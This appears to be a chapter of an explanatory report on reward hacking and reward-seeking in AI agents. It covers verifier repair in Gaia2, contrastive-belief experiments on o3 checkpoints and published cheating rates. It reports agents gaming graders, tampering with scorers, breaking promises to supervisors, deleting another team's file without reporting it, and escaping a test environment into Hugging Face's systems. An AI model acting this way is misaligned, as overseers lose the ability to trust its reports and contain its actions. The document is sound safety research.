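A developer can also repair the checker once a policy has exploited it. Researchers at Meta did this with the verifier for Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios set in a simulated smartphone. In one example from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to message the colleagues it will meet that day, ask who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

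The verifier ignores anything the agent only reads and compares every action that changes something with a list people prepared for that scenario. The number of calls to each tool must match, so a request sent twice would fail here, unlike in AppWorld. Identifiers must match exactly, but a language model uses a rubric to judge free text, such as the wording of a message. The verifier also checks that actions come in a workable order and at the right time.

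A policy learned to game an earlier version of this verifier during training, and the team then repaired it. The published design includes checks against hacking in the comparison of the agent's actions with the reference actions. On 450 runs that people had labeled, it performed far better than a language model judging on its own:

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
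| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Combined checks | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that the language model alone accepted about a third of the failed runs, while the combined checks accepted less than 1 percent. The improvement depended on the lists of correct actions, so the same checks could not score an agent on a task that lacked such a list.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

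In the small-model experiments, a policy had to produce a hack by chance before training could reinforce it. But a large model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The researchers come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI. They had seen an OpenAI model answer 4 when asked for a random odd number, because stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

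Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering a grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behavior. Its responses then look the same as those of a model that shares the designer's aims, and reading its reasoning doesn't reliably tell the two apart, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

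The team therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbooks that describe what graders reward. Changing one belief would not have been enough to show why the model's behavior changed. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and then writes more of them, it may have inferred that users like them too, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind.

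So the researchers trained two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. The first copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them and the gap would stay near zero.

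Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. Gaps between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation stayed comparatively flat and near zero, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

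The effect also appeared when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
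|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team checked the method on models whose tendencies it already knew. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, had a mean gap of 33 points before Redwood Research, another safety group, trained it to hack rewards, and 86 points after. The gap grew much less in a second hacking model, Kimi K2.5, and Redwood had independently judged that this model absorbed the hacking less deeply. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, one of four coding evaluations, the gaps always favored the authority that version was trained to please.

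These results come from checkpoints that OpenAI has not released, and the o3 that the public used had further training. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on that run, but they can use the method on models with open weights. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward. Anthropic also found that such awareness could affect Fable 5's behavior, which detecting awareness alone would not establish.

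Reward-seeking makes it harder to predict which flaws in a rule a model can exploit. An estimate based on how often the starting policy triggers a flaw by accident will be too low for a model that looks for the flaw on purpose. Such a model could also apply what it has learned about graders to a new rule on the first attempt.

### Cheating rates in released models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company has tested 20 models. It keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, which also prevents others from checking whether each one is fair.

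The tracker gives the rates for OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models and Google's Gemini 4 models. The other rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
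| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent may therefore reflect only one or two runs, but chance can't explain the difference between 1 and 60 percent. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The definition covers more than reward hacking in response to a training reward, and the rates don't show which rule, if any, taught a model to behave this way.

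A few months earlier, a different test found much higher rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models tried to solve 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, leaving 26.1 percent of attempts as honest successes. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs.

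Telling the models not to cheat helped. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a warning increased cheating in some cases. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the evaluation's infrastructure. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

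These rates depend on the tasks, the tools an agent can use and how well the auditors recognize cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses the last problem by planting hacks that a program can detect, so the count doesn't depend on human inspection or a judge model. It also compares prompts that reveal different amounts about the hack, to test whether a warning prevents only the behavior it names or also prevents exploits that the warning's author didn't foresee.

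### Two readings of a low rate

The low rates for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, and for Google's Gemini 4 models compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, could mean that newer models behave better. Developers may have fixed the checks that rewarded cheating, or trained the models to respect limits. The results on private scenarios support this reading because models can't have memorized those scenarios. The success of plain instructions against cheating also supports it.

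The other reading is that newer models have become better at recognizing what a grader wants. The o3 checkpoints illustrate this possibility. When the model believed that honesty earned the reward, it broke its promise 24 percent of the time at the earlier checkpoint and 9 percent at the late one. An evaluator who saw only those numbers would report a large improvement. But over the same period of training, promise-breaking rose from 40 to 87 percent when the model believed that finishing the task earned the reward.

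Both readings can be partly true of the same model, and Gray Swan's rates alone aren't enough to tell them apart. An agent that recognizes a test for cheating will get a low score whether it objects to cheating or merely expects a penalty. Hiding the scenarios prevents a model from memorizing them, but it can still recognize that it is being tested for cheating.

Comparing copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards could help distinguish the interpretations, because the task stays the same. This requires fine-tuning the model, and preferably several checkpoints from its training. For closed models, only the developer or an outside group with the developer's permission can do that.
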